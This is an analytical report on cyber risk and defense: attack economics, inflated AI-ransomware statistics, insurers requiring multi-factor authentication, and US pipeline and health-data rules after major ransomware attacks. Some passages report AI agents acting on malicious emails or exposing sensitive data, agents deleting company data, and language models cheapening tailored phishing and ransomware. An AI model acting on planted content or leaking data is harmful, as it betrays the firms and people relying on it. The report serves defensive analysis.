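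Gallagher assumes that the chance of a flood stays constant, so a rush to buy insurance after one is either an overreaction to an unchanged risk or a belated correction. The chance of an AI-assisted attack, however, may be rising. If it is, an attack on a competitor gives security managers new information, and a quick response is reasonable. The later decline in protection is harder to defend. More than two-thirds of the American properties exposed to flooding have no flood insurance, according to estimates that Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite, so the surges in buying after each disaster have left most owners unprotected.

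### Why most possible attacks never happen

The errors described so far all lead to too little protection. Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, two researchers at Microsoft, argued for years that security experts err toward too much. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from the fact that most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although an expert could name many ways to attack them. It explains this by arguing that a criminal who attacks people in bulk must make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get a criminal into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it could bring in.

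Herley sets out the reasoning in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, written in the early 2010s, when there were about two billion internet users. Even if there had been two million criminals, each would have had a thousand users to attend to, so they could not have kept trying against every user until something worked. Scalable attacks, such as mass phishing, cost little more for a million targets than for a thousand. They reach everybody, so everybody needs to defend against them, but they are also conspicuous and attract both defenders and rival criminals. Most kinds of attack need some work for each victim, and the proceeds must cover that work.

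A criminal's main obstacle is finding the right victims. Suppose an attack costs $100 in labor and a success brings in $2,000, so the criminal breaks even if one attempt in 20 succeeds. If only one person in 10,000 would fall for it, the criminal needs a visible sign about 500 times as common among those people as among everyone else. Medical tests rarely distinguish between groups that well. By Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. A criminal with a weak sign can profitably attack only the few most promising targets, so most vulnerable people are never attacked.

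The criminal then has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password also needs a "money mule" to pass the money on in a form the bank cannot recover, and each mule can be used for one or two thefts. Herley cites an estimate that one network of hijacked computers, which sent a third of the world's spam in 2010, earned its owners $2.7 million.

Herley concludes that defenders should give priority to attacks that have clearly succeeded, and accepts that they must to some degree make these judgments after the fact. On this view, a reactive defense is often right, because nobody has the resources to block every possible attack and most predictions of harm will be wrong.

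The history of cybercrime statistics supports this distrust of predictions. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains how a single survey answer can produce an enormous total. If one person in a sample of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, the average loss is $50, which becomes $10 billion across 200 million adults. Exaggerations do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. In a 2006 US government survey of identity theft, officials threw out two answers that would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the total. In Britain, Straight Statistics' *Cybercrime claims* (2011) compared one large estimate with the 592 victims of that fraud whom the national reporting center had identified in a year. The true number was surely higher, since many people never report a fraud, but a defender who had budgeted from such estimates would have spent too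 much.

Ransomware weakens the case today because the victim pays the attacker directly, which removes much of the difficulty of turning access into money. Herley mentions it in one sentence, as a strategy that works best against people without good backups. Ransomware also suits attacks on companies. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that criminals who work on one victim at a time need targets whose wealth is both visible and concentrated. Few individuals fit that description, but many companies publish their revenue.

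AI lowers the cost of targeting each victim. Herley's examples of attacks that cannot scale include phishing messages based on research about the recipient and long manipulative conversations, but language models can now produce both in bulk. If the $100 attack cost $2, the criminal would break even with one success in 1,000 and would need a sign only ten times as common among the vulnerable as among everyone else, which is weaker than the sign a mammogram provides. The AI itself already costs less than that. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* reports that a prototype from New York University used about $0.70 of commercial AI services per complete attack, and that freely available models would remove even that expense. The full cost must be higher, because the $0.70 doesn't include breaking in or collecting a ransom.

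Murphy and Stone attribute the shortage of trained criminals partly to well-paid, lawful software jobs and the fear of arrest. They also cite a UK government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. By Herley's reasoning, most of the businesses without such a policy were making a reasonable bet. But the bet depended on how much an attack cost the attacker, which the businesses never controlled.

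### Counting the attacks that use AI

If AI is changing the rate of attacks, the share of attacks that use it should be a useful early sign. Estimates of that share differ so much that they cannot be measuring the same thing.

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper published in April 2025 by researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security, covered 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024. It attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups that used AI. According to the summary, AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", but the researchers had classified the groups, not the individual attacks. If a group had used a chatbot once to polish a ransom note, all of its attacks would count. If these groups had used AI in one attack out of ten, the true share would have been about 8%.

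The classification of the gangs was also weak. Two of them, LockBit and RansomHub, accounted for 1,363 attacks, so the classification of nearly half the sample depended on whether those two used AI. For a third gang, Akira, the paper cited an article warning that it was poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which isn't evidence about the two years before. The paper even called the 2017 WannaCry attack AI-powered.

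The figure spread anyway, and in September 2025 Sivesind's *When Ransomware Meets AI* told readers of a security news site that it came from comprehensive real-world data. Then the security researcher Kevin Beaumont attacked the paper, and MIT withdrew it. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that the school promised a revised version. Marcus Hutchins, who had activated WannaCry's kill switch, also mocked the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

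Beaumont held that AI ransomware did not exist. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that companies that respond to incidents all find the same familiar ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment at the edge of the network. This was good evidence that AI had not introduced new ways to break in, but poor evidence that criminals weren't using AI, since a stolen password looks the same whether a person or a language model wrote the message that obtained it.

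Surveys by security companies have a different weakness, which is a broad definition of an incident. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) examines a survey about attacks on companies' AI agents, which IRONSCALES, a seller of AI-based email security, released in October 2026. Of 501 American managers in IT and security, 77% said an agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorized content in the past year. The company's chief executive told Hinton that an AI tool that merely summarized a phishing email would count. Summarizing or acting on a malicious email was the most common type of incident. More worrying, about a quarter of all the managers reported that an AI tool had exposed sensitive information, but this figure includes suspected cases. The company had no data on financial losses.

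The FBI's 1% figure for business email compromise errs in the other direction because it counts only cases in which the victim mentioned AI. Averaging it with the 80% figure would be meaningless, since the two cover different crimes and use different tests for AI.

The main obstacle is that the evidence of AI use is mostly on the attacker's side, and better definitions would not change that. An investigator at a victim company can see the email that arrived, the account that logged in and the files that were taken. But nothing in a fluent email proves that a machine wrote it, and an AI agent moving through a network uses the same commands as a person. Unusual speed is a clue, but ordinary scripts are also fast. The company that runs the AI model may have a record of the attacker's requests, but no outsider has one if the attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

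Sometimes a malicious program contains instructions for an AI model, which makes its use of AI plain but does not show whether criminals are using the program. A researcher at the security company ESET found such a program and took it for ransomware in criminal use, but it was the New York University prototype. According to Slashdot, ESET replied that it was still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

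A manager choosing a safeguard often doesn't need to know what share of attacks use AI. A hardware security key protects against a fake login page whether or not AI was used to make it, so the decision to buy keys depends on how many such pages employees will encounter. The share matters more for forecasting. If it rises while the total number of attacks stays level, criminals are probably using AI to save work. If both rise, AI may be enabling attacks on firms that criminals used to ignore.

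### Estimating a rate that is changing

When the past rate of successful attacks is a poor guide, managers can break the risk into parts they can observe sooner. The yearly chance of a successful attack is roughly the number of serious attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. With 200 attempts a year and a success rate of one in 100,000, the yearly risk is 0.2%. If attempts increase tenfold and the success rate doubles, the risk rises to 4%. The firm may not suffer a breach for several years, but the extra attempts appear in its logs within weeks.

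Capability tests help estimate an attack's chance of success. A tester gives an AI model a task, such as breaking into a copy of a company network, and records whether it succeeds, how long it takes and what it costs. The results can be available before any criminal has used the model. They show only what is possible, so Herley's objection that many possible attacks do not pay applies in full. An unmonitored test network will also make the model look more dangerous than it would be against an alert defender. The cost of each success is therefore as important as the success rate. A model that breaks in one time in 50 at $1 an attempt costs an average of $50 per success, which makes it a greater threat to small firms than a model that always succeeds but costs $5,000.

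Prices in criminal markets provide another estimate of attackers' costs. Herley reports that criminals were paying $100 to $180 for access to a thousand hijacked computers in rich countries, and that stolen bank passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. He inferred from the low prices that stealing access was easy and turning it into money was hard. A rise in such prices without a shortage of stolen passwords would suggest that criminals had found an easier way to make money from them. Other leading indicators, which tend to change before losses do, include the time between the release of a patch and the first working attack on the flaw it fixes, and the number of intrusions that a firm stopped only by luck.

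None of these gives a precise rate, but a manager may not need one. Suppose a safeguard costs £50,000 a year, takes two years to install and would prevent an attack that costs the firm £10 million. If the rate of attacks stays at 0.1% a year, the safeguard saves an average of £10,000 a year and is a waste of money. If the rate climbs to 6.4%, it saves £640,000 a year. The safeguard breaks even when the chance of the climb is about 6%, so the manager only has to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than that. Test results and attackers' costs are relevant to that judgment. The firm's own record is almost irrelevant, because even if the rate is climbing, the firm has a 99.7% chance of a first year without an attack. The combined record of 1,000 firms is more informative, since they would suffer about one attack in that year if the rate were flat and three or four if it were climbing.

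## Ransomware and the insurers who began to require stronger logins

An insurer sees the claims of thousands of firms, so it should notice that attacks are becoming more common before most of its customers do. It also loses money when they are attacked, and it can refuse to cover a firm that lacks a safeguard. Researchers and governments have therefore hoped for about two decades that insurers would get firms to adopt defenses sooner. When ransomware spread, American and British insurers started to demand better logins and backups, but only after about two years of growing losses.

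### Cheap cover and short questionnaires

Insurers first sold cyber policies in the 1990s, and the market grew in the United States as new laws made firms liable for losing personal data. At first, insurers examined each applicant's security closely. The business was profitable, so more insurers entered it in the 2010s, and as they competed for customers, they dropped most of these checks.

MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021), in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, studied the market as this period was ending. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, with funding from the NCSC. Between July 2020 and January 2021 they interviewed 53 people, 33 from the insurance industry and the rest from security companies, other businesses, research and government. Interviewees from industry, business and government agreed that insurance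 had yet to improve security much. One insurer said that policies had become so cheap and broad that they offered "neither carrot nor stick".

A small firm might have to answer only four questions to get a policy, while one of Britain's hundred largest listed companies could expect site visits and interviews. MacColl and his colleagues cite a study of pricing formulas that insurers had filed with American regulators, which found that 45% left out the customer's security. A representative of an industry body asked insurers whether a Cyber Essentials certificate made a policy cheaper, and they said it probably didn't. Insurers' contracts could have made payment conditional on certain safeguards, but most insurers felt unable to reject a claim even when the customer had been negligent.

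An underwriter recalled that a firm could answer no to every question about its safeguards and still get cover. No insurer could easily change this alone, because one that insisted on multi-factor authentication would lose customers to competitors that didn't. Brokers, who look for policies on customers' behalf, made it easy to switch. Some insurers wanted to agree on minimum standards but feared that regulators would see the agreement as anti-competitive.

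### Two years of losses

The insurers had some warning, since ransomware gangs were already turning from individuals to whole organizations in 2016, often entering through the poorly protected remote logins that multi-factor authentication is meant to secure. Some gangs moved on to larger companies in 2019, and late that year gangs also began to steal files before encrypting them, which gave even victims with good backups a reason to pay. The average ransom rose from $84,116 in the last quarter of 2019 to $220,298 in the first quarter of 2021.

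Aon, an insurance broker, recorded a 323% increase in its clients' ransomware claims between the start of 2019 and the end of 2021. Each claim could also be large, because a company that can't open its files may have to stop trading, and cyber policies typically cover the lost income. Insurers had been used to claims for stolen personal data, which mostly involved legal costs and notifying customers. Most policyholders had no reliable offline backups, so they had to choose between paying the ransom and a long stoppage.

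The loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. By industry counts, it was about 34% for American stand-alone cyber policies in 2018 and 73% in 2020. If commissions, salaries and other costs took another 30% of premiums, an insurer with these loss ratios made 36 cents on each premium dollar in 2018 and lost three cents in 2020.

*Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) followed up the first RUSI study with 65 interviews, held between September 2021 and February 2022, with specialists including underwriters, brokers, attack investigators, officials and companies that buy insurance. A former insurance executive said that insurers had at first absorbed the losses because they were still worried about market share. That changed around the start of 2021, a few months before the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

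Insurers raised premiums first. A survey by an association of brokers found that the price of cyber policies rose by an average of 18% in the first quarter of 2021. *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (Mott, Turner and colleagues, 2023) reports that an insurance specialist put the increase over the year to February 2022 at roughly 100%. For many customers, insurers also lowered the maximum payout for ransomware or asked them to share the loss.

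During 2021, insurers lengthened their questionnaires and added a separate one on ransomware, which firms of every size had to complete. They required almost every customer, except some very small businesses, to use MFA, at least for remote logins, and to keep regularly updated off-site backups. Many insurers also asked for endpoint detection and response, software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an intruder, but the RUSI interviews do not show that this was as widespread. Some policies took effect immediately on condition that the customer installed MFA within 30 or 60 days. One insurer refused to offer terms to any firm with a remote-desktop connection open to the internet until the firm closed it.

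MFA and offline backups had been available for years by then. Insurers took about two years to respond after ransomware claims began to climb, and the new rules took up to another year to reach every policyholder, because a firm that had renewed a yearly policy in December 2020 might not see the new questionnaire until the following December. Insurers could have demanded these safeguards when gangs began to attack organizations, but they waited until claims made the old terms unprofitable.

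### How a policy changes the decision

Suppose a firm has a 3% yearly chance of an attack that would cost it £2 million, and multi-factor authentication (MFA) would lower the chance to 1% for £20,000 a year (the numbers are invented). Without insurance, MFA reduces the firm's average losses by £40,000 a year, so it is worth buying. If insurance covers everything above the first £100,000 of a loss, MFA reduces the firm's average losses by only £2,000 a year and is no longer worth its cost to the firm. Economists call this moral hazard: people take less care when someone else bears the loss.

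The insurer would save the other £38,000. A discount of perhaps £25,000 for using MFA would therefore undo the moral hazard and leave both sides better off. It might even prompt firms that had never considered MFA to buy it. But the insurer has to know how much MFA reduces the risk and be able to check that the customer uses it.

Mott and colleagues reviewed the earlier literature and found no demonstration that moral hazard weakens firms' security. Some interviewees nevertheless described something like moral hazard. One broker said that customers had known what they needed to do about security but found it easy to postpone while insurance was cheap. Another said that county councils had failed to invest for years and had used insurance as a crutch. These are the impressions of people who sell insurance, and nobody compared the councils with similar ones that had no policy.

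The security company Sophos surveyed 5,600 professionals in 31 countries and found that 89% of organizations hit by ransomware in the past year had cyber insurance, compared with 70% of those that had not been hit. Moral hazard, in which insured firms take less care, could explain this difference, but so could victims buying insurance after an attack, gangs choosing insured targets, or firms with weak security being more likely to buy a policy. Insurance cannot explain most firms' delay, at least in Britain, where only 7% of businesses had a dedicated cyber policy in 2023 and many had no cover at all.

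### Answers that nobody checks

Questionnaires are a weak way to inspect a company's security. Mott and colleagues heard of a client whose insurer required backup procedures. The client had them but hadn't made a backup for 18 months. Another company had truthfully told its insurer that it had endpoint monitoring everywhere. When a security consultant tested the system, it did not stop a well-known tool for stealing passwords, because nobody had switched the software from learning mode to blocking mode.

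Many insurers also scan the parts of a customer's network that are visible from the internet. These scans can find open remote-desktop connections, which ransomware gangs also look for, but they don't cover backups or how staff behave. One scan rated a security company at very high risk of ransomware because it had found only a network that the company deliberately left open for training.

Better inspection is expensive. An incident responder told Mott and his colleagues that a reasonable security assessment costs at least £15,000, and that most organizations pay little more than that for their policy. Insurers have hardly any reason to inspect their smallest customers. One interviewee said that if a firm with a turnover of £500,000 pays £1,500 for its policy, it is cheaper to send the firm a new laptop after an attack than to assess its security.

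An insurer can instead check a customer's defenses after an attack and refuse to pay if the customer misrepresented them. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to void the policy of a ransomware victim that had misrepresented its use of MFA, and the two sides then agreed to void it. The threat of losing cover gives every customer a reason to describe its defenses accurately. But several insurers told MacColl and colleagues for their 2023 study that they would rather keep their customers than enforce such conditions strictly. The same attitude had weakened the market before 2021.

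Insurers also know little about which safeguards work. A 2018 survey by the accounting firm PwC found that they had an average of seven years of claims data, and an insurer in the first RUSI study dismissed the data from nine of the past ten years as useless because the risk changes so fast. Insurers' claims departments concentrate on the financial side of an incident and often don't get a written report on how the attackers broke in. Lawyers may block such reports in case someone uses them in a lawsuit. Insurers don't like to share claims data either, because they regard it as a competitive advantage. So in the worked example, an insurer can't tell whether MFA saves it £38,000 or almost nothing.

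### Paying the ransom

Insurance might also make the threat worse. Reimbursing a ransom may cost an insurer less than covering weeks of lost income, but the ransom funds attacks on other firms, most of which that insurer doesn't cover. Competition between insurers doesn't remove this externality.

MacColl and colleagues found no compelling evidence that insured victims are much more likely to pay ransoms, and thought that many get better advice than uninsured victims. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) reports that opinions are divided. In its model, both sides can be right because the effect of insurance depends on how badly an attack interrupts the business and whether the attackers have stolen sensitive data.

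There is better evidence that insurance affects the size of ransom demands than that it attracts attacks. Gangs that find a victim's policy among the stolen files have used it to demand more money. A member of the REvil gang said in an interview that insured organizations were especially attractive targets. MacColl and his colleagues nevertheless think the claim that gangs seek out insured victims is overstated, because criminals also care about how easy a victim is to break into.

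Insurers of kidnapping risks face a similar problem and have developed rules for negotiating ransoms. For *Insurance as Crime Governance*, Shortland, Keatinge and MacColl brought specialists together to compare kidnap and cyber insurance, and the specialists agreed that cyber insurers could not simply copy those rules. Shortland and her colleagues instead want cyber insurers to identify the best ways to prevent and handle attacks and to create institutions that can enforce them, perhaps with government help. In Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation, insurers never required safeguards, and selling more insurance changed almost nothing.

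### Did the new conditions prevent attacks?

The 2023 RUSI report and the paper by Mott and his colleagues agree that insurers raised firms' security standards, but they are not independent evidence because both draw on the same 65 interviews and the same workshop of 49 people. Mott and his colleagues count 96 participants because 31 people at the workshop had not been interviewed. Nearly half the interviewees worked in insurance and so had some interest in believing that it improves security, though many were frank about its failings.

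The interviews are good evidence that insurers changed their demands, and fairly good evidence that customers responded. Underwriters described rejected firms that installed the missing safeguards and returned two or three months later. In the most convincing example, one insurer scanned all its customers for a serious flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021, found about 750 with the flaw and contacted them by phone and email. Within a couple of weeks, only five or six still had it. These firms were already customers, so the improvement did not come from the insurer choosing safer ones.

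It is harder to establish whether such changes reduced losses. Corvus, an American insurer that scanned its customers for weaknesses that ransomware gangs exploit, reported a 65% fall in ransomware claims between April and September 2020. Claims were rising elsewhere at the time, but the figure is Corvus's own, covers only six months and has no comparison group. An executive at another specialist insurer told the RUSI workshop that the company's data did not clearly show that MFA made much difference. MacColl and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has a definite answer.

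An improving loss ratio does not by itself show that security has improved. If an insurer doubles its premiums and pays the same claims, a loss ratio of 73% falls to 36.5%. American loss ratios improved in 2021 as premiums surged, so higher premiums account for at least part of the improvement.

Even a fall in claims could be misleading, because an insurer can achieve it by choosing safer customers. Imagine an insurer with 1,000 customers. The 700 that use MFA each have a 1% yearly chance of a successful attack, and the other 300 each have a 4% chance, so the insurer can expect 19 claims a year, a rate of 1.9%. If it drops the 300, its claims rate falls to 1%, but all 19 attacks still happen, and 12 of the victims now have no insurance. If the 300 instead install MFA and become as safe as the others, the rate also falls to 1%, but there are only 10 attacks.

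A third possibility is that firms with MFA are safer because they are better run. In that case, the 300 firms would install MFA to satisfy the insurer and still suffer about 12 attacks a year. This is a practical concern, given the hospitals that Angst and his colleagues classed as symbolic adopters and the company that left its monitoring software in learning mode.

Interviewees told Mott and colleagues that education, healthcare, manufacturing, airlines and local government had become difficult or impossible to insure. Insurers sometimes turned away organizations with excellent security because of their sector. Requiring MFA as a condition of cover gives an organization a reason to install it, but a council that will be refused anyway has no such reason, and the public is left to pay for the next attack.

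Insurers could separate these effects if they pooled their records. Firms renew their policies in different months, mostly for reasons unrelated to security, so some had to install MFA in early 2021 and others almost a year later. If MFA prevents attacks, the firms that renewed early should have suffered fewer before the others installed it. A study of these records would have to keep counting attacks on firms that lost coverage, or it would repeat the mistake of measuring only the customers who remained.

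The new conditions probably prevented some attacks, since strong remote logins block a route that gangs are known to use. The size of the effect is unknown, but it was probably greatest among smaller firms that had few safeguards and wanted insurance, because many large companies already met the conditions.

### AI risks inside ordinary policies

Insurers have also had to pay for digital attacks under policies that never mentioned them, which they call silent coverage. After the destructive NotPetya program spread around the world in 2017, the drug company Merck and the food company Mondelez claimed for the damage under their property insurance. Insurers collect no premium for a risk covered this way, ask the customer no questions about it, and may not know how much they could lose.

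Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that insurers are repeating this mistake with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no supervision. An agent might delete a company's data, or give a customer harmful advice that leads to a lawsuit. They say existing cyber, professional and general liability policies cover most of this risk without naming it. Companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, so the unpriced risk is probably growing quickly too.

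Trout and three co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurer that specializes in AI. The company stands to gain if businesses decide they need separate AI insurance. The report also has contributors from large insurers, brokers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, but only Trout is presumed to endorse all of it.

Trout and his colleagues cite two surveys as a sign that underwriters underestimate the danger of AI, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. In one, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, who responded thought that their customers managed AI risks adequately. In the other, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. A business that uses AI only to draft letters can manage its risks adequately without such a system.

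By 2026, some insurers had begun to exclude losses from AI, and a few were offering policies that explicitly covered them, though inconsistently. They acted earlier than they did with ransomware, when they kept selling broad cover until losses forced them to stop. There are already lawsuits over AI, some over deaths, but the report doesn't describe a surge in claims like the one from ransomware in 2019 to 2021.

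An exclusion protects the insurer early, but it doesn't necessarily protect anyone else. In the earlier example, the firm would again be uninsured and have the full £40,000 incentive to buy the safeguard. That removes the moral hazard, but also the insurer's reason to inspect the firm or tell it which safeguards to use. A small company that doesn't understand its AI system may need that advice more than a financial incentive.

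Most of the report concerns a firm's own AI agents, but a loosely worded clause excluding any loss "arising from AI" might also exclude losses from ransomware sent by criminals who had used AI, as some did in the attacks of October 2026. Firms and insurers would then argue over whether the attackers had used AI, and the attackers would hold most of the evidence.

Trout and his colleagues want insurers to offer explicit cover for AI agents, with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030. They propose a shared database of incidents, common standards, outside audits and regular monitoring. Insurers would decide whom to cover and what to charge using tests of how an agent performs, including deliberate attempts to make it fail, instead of a long claims record. The tests would help with one weakness of cyber insurance before 2021, when insurers had little reliable claims data and often set prices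 by subjective judgment or by what competitors charged. Past claims would be an even poorer guide for AI agents, because the length of the tasks they can complete alone is doubling about every four months, a pace that would increase it eightfold during a one-year policy.

An agent may behave differently in a customer's business than it did in testing. A single fault could also affect many customers at once, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. For now, Trout and his colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at those suppliers, which would leave firms uninsured against a risk they can do little about.

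The plan also needs insurers to cooperate, which they did not do when ransomware claims began to rise. An insurer that pays for thorough testing will have higher costs than one that sends out a questionnaire, and customers may again choose the cheaper policy. Trout and his colleagues point out that insurers worked together in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity. The report also asks regulators to encourage or order insurers to end silent AI coverage by a set date. Insurers tightened their ransomware terms when their losses became too large, but a deadline would apply to all of them at once, whether or not they had suffered losses.

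## Pipelines and health data, where security rules followed an attack

A regulator can require the same safeguard across a whole industry, so no firm loses customers by adopting it first. Two American agencies had held that power over pipelines and health records for more than a decade but used it only lightly. In 2021 and again in 2024, a ransomware gang got into a major company through a remote login that required only a password. The pipeline agency issued binding orders three weeks after the first attack. The health agency proposed new rules after the second, a far larger breach, but had not finalized them by late 2026.

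### Colonial Pipeline

In 2007, Congress authorized the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to regulate pipeline security. TSA chose voluntary guidelines instead and kept them voluntary despite several calls for mandatory standards, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that TSA did not track which companies followed the guidelines.

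The warnings go back to about 2012, when federal officials alerted gas companies to intrusions by hackers working for the Chinese state, who had targeted 23 pipeline operators and got into at least 13. In December 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that TSA's pipeline security staff had at one point shrunk to a single person. At least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems had told TSA that they had no critical facilities, which exempted them from the stricter parts of the guidelines.

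Multi-factor authentication (MFA) was cheap by the time Colonial Pipeline was attacked. Google had offered it free to all account holders since 2011, a reasonable date for when the defense became available, and business versions cost a few dollars per user a month. Colonial, whose pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast, had an old remote-access account that it believed nobody used. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that the account's password was complicated but that the login did not require MFA. TSA had also offered Colonial a voluntary security review, which the company put off because of the pandemic and an office move.

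On 7 May 2021 a gang called DarkSide encrypted Colonial Pipeline's business network. The company then shut down the pipeline, fearing that the infection would reach the pipeline's controls. Thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million, about half of which the Justice Department recovered. Drivers and fuel sellers bore losses they could not have prevented.

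TSA's *Enhancing Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021) took effect on 28 May. It ordered critical operators to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents to the government and look for gaps in their defenses. A July directive added specific measures, including multifactor authentication. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* lists an alert about the Chinese campaign of 2011 to 2013 among the grounds for the July directive. The government had published that alert only that month.

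TSA (2026) reported in January that all 100 operators under the directives had approved security plans. These 100, out of more than 2,200 pipeline operators in the country, carry 85% of the gas and hazardous liquids. Three companies told TSA that their early plans, submitted between 2021 and 2023, often went through several revisions because the requirements were confusing. Later versions of the directive set outcomes and let companies choose how to reach them. A security specialist quoted by SecurityWeek welcomed the change. TSA estimates that each operator spends 800 hours and about $75,000 a year on the required paperwork. The yearly total for all 100 is less than twice what Colonial paid the gang, though it excludes the cost of the safeguards themselves.

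Pipelines therefore went about ten years between the arrival of cheap MFA and an order to use it, and up to two more before their plans were approved. An approved plan does not prove that the safeguards work, as demonstrated by the hospitals that bought security tools mainly for show. TSA inspects the operators but treats their plans as sensitive and does not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether successful attacks have become rarer.

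### An early defense for the railroads

The attack on Colonial Pipeline also changed the rules for railroads, which had suffered nothing comparable. In November 2021, the rail industry's security chief told a House committee that the directives TSA was preparing for railroads were unnecessary, according to Progressive Railroading's *TSA’s new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR’s Farmer tells Congress*. The industry had sent TSA its own proposal that summer and received no answer.

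TSA went ahead, and the freight railroad CN sued over the version that required network segmentation, continuous monitoring and prompt patching. TSA estimated that a similar permanent rule would cost freight railroads about $100 million a year, much of which they were already spending. CN argued that an emergency is a sudden, definite event such as a flood, not a threat that lasts for years. Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA* describes a brief in which two railroad associations backed CN and complained that constant renewal of emergency orders had denied them any chance to comment. Nine states also sided with CN.

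In *Grand Trunk Corporation v. TSA* (2025), the Seventh Circuit rejected a challenge by railroads to a TSA security directive. The law lets TSA skip public comment whenever it determines that it must act immediately to protect transport, and the court noted that American emergencies often last for decades. It also held that TSA need not weigh costs against benefits before issuing a directive. The ruling matters for early defense in general because it let TSA rely on intelligence about Russia and China instead of a record of attacks on railroads. However, the companies had less say in rules that they had to pay for.

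### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers, and handled about 15 billion transactions a year. UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, bought it in October 2022. On 24 January 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary security goals for the health sector, and the basic goals included multi-factor authentication (MFA). On 12 February criminals used a stolen password to enter a remote-access portal at Change that had no MFA. Nine days later they encrypted Change's systems.

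Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that company policy required MFA on every system reachable from the internet. UnitedHealth was still upgrading Change's older technology and had not yet upgraded this portal. The company paid a ransom of $22 million. Pharmacies could not process some prescriptions, and many hospitals and clinics went weeks without their usual payments. In a national hospital association's survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial harm and 74% effects on patient care. The attack cost UnitedHealth about $3 billion in 2024. It also exposed the data of about 193 million people, more than half the US population, though the company had first reported 100 million.

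UnitedHealth lost much more than Colonial did. It had already decided to use MFA everywhere but, like Equifax, had not finished carrying out its own decision.

The existing health-data security rule, issued in 2003 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), left room for such gaps by letting an organization replace or omit some safeguards if it documented why they were unreasonable in its case. On 27 December 2024 HHS proposed to end most of this discretion. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* lists the main proposed requirements: encryption, MFA, network segmentation, yearly simulated attacks, and proof that contractors have their own technical safeguards.

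HHS had already announced in December 2023, two months before the attack, that it would start revising the rule the following spring. The Change Healthcare attack made the revision more urgent and probably influenced its details, especially the attention to contractors. By then MFA had been cheap for 13 years, and insurers had been asking customers to use it since 2021.

### Where the rules stand

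In July 2026 the government's regulatory agenda moved the health rule from "final rule stage" to "long term actions" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). The target for a final version slipped from May 2026 to July 2027. HHS has not withdrawn the proposal, and it could still become final after a long delay. According to Alder's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (2026), a separate HIPAA privacy rule became final in November 2026, almost six years after HHS proposed it.

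Cost was the main objection. HHS estimated that the rule would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. In February 2025 a coalition of hospital and clinic associations asked the president and the health secretary to rescind the proposal, which they called an unfunded burden with unrealistic deadlines. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, also expects compliance to be slow and expensive. The director of the HHS office responsible for the rule has responded by listing the costs of a breach, including lawsuits, investigations and possible penalties, according to TechTarget. This argument is most persuasive to organizations that expect to be attacked.

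Pipelines and railroads still operate under emergency orders that TSA has to renew. TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, proposed in November 2024, would make the requirements permanent for about 290 pipeline, rail and bus operators at a cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. The Seventh Circuit judges thought in August 2025 that a final rule was near, but it was still not final in June 2026. DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* lists three actions that TSA plans for the year, and this rule is not among them.

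Congress also responded to Colonial and the SolarWinds espionage campaign with a 2022 law on incident reporting. It will require an estimated 316,000 organizations to report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These reports would supply the base rates that firms and insurers lack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which must write the detailed rule, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then aimed for September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). At the end of September, Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) still described the rule as expected soon.

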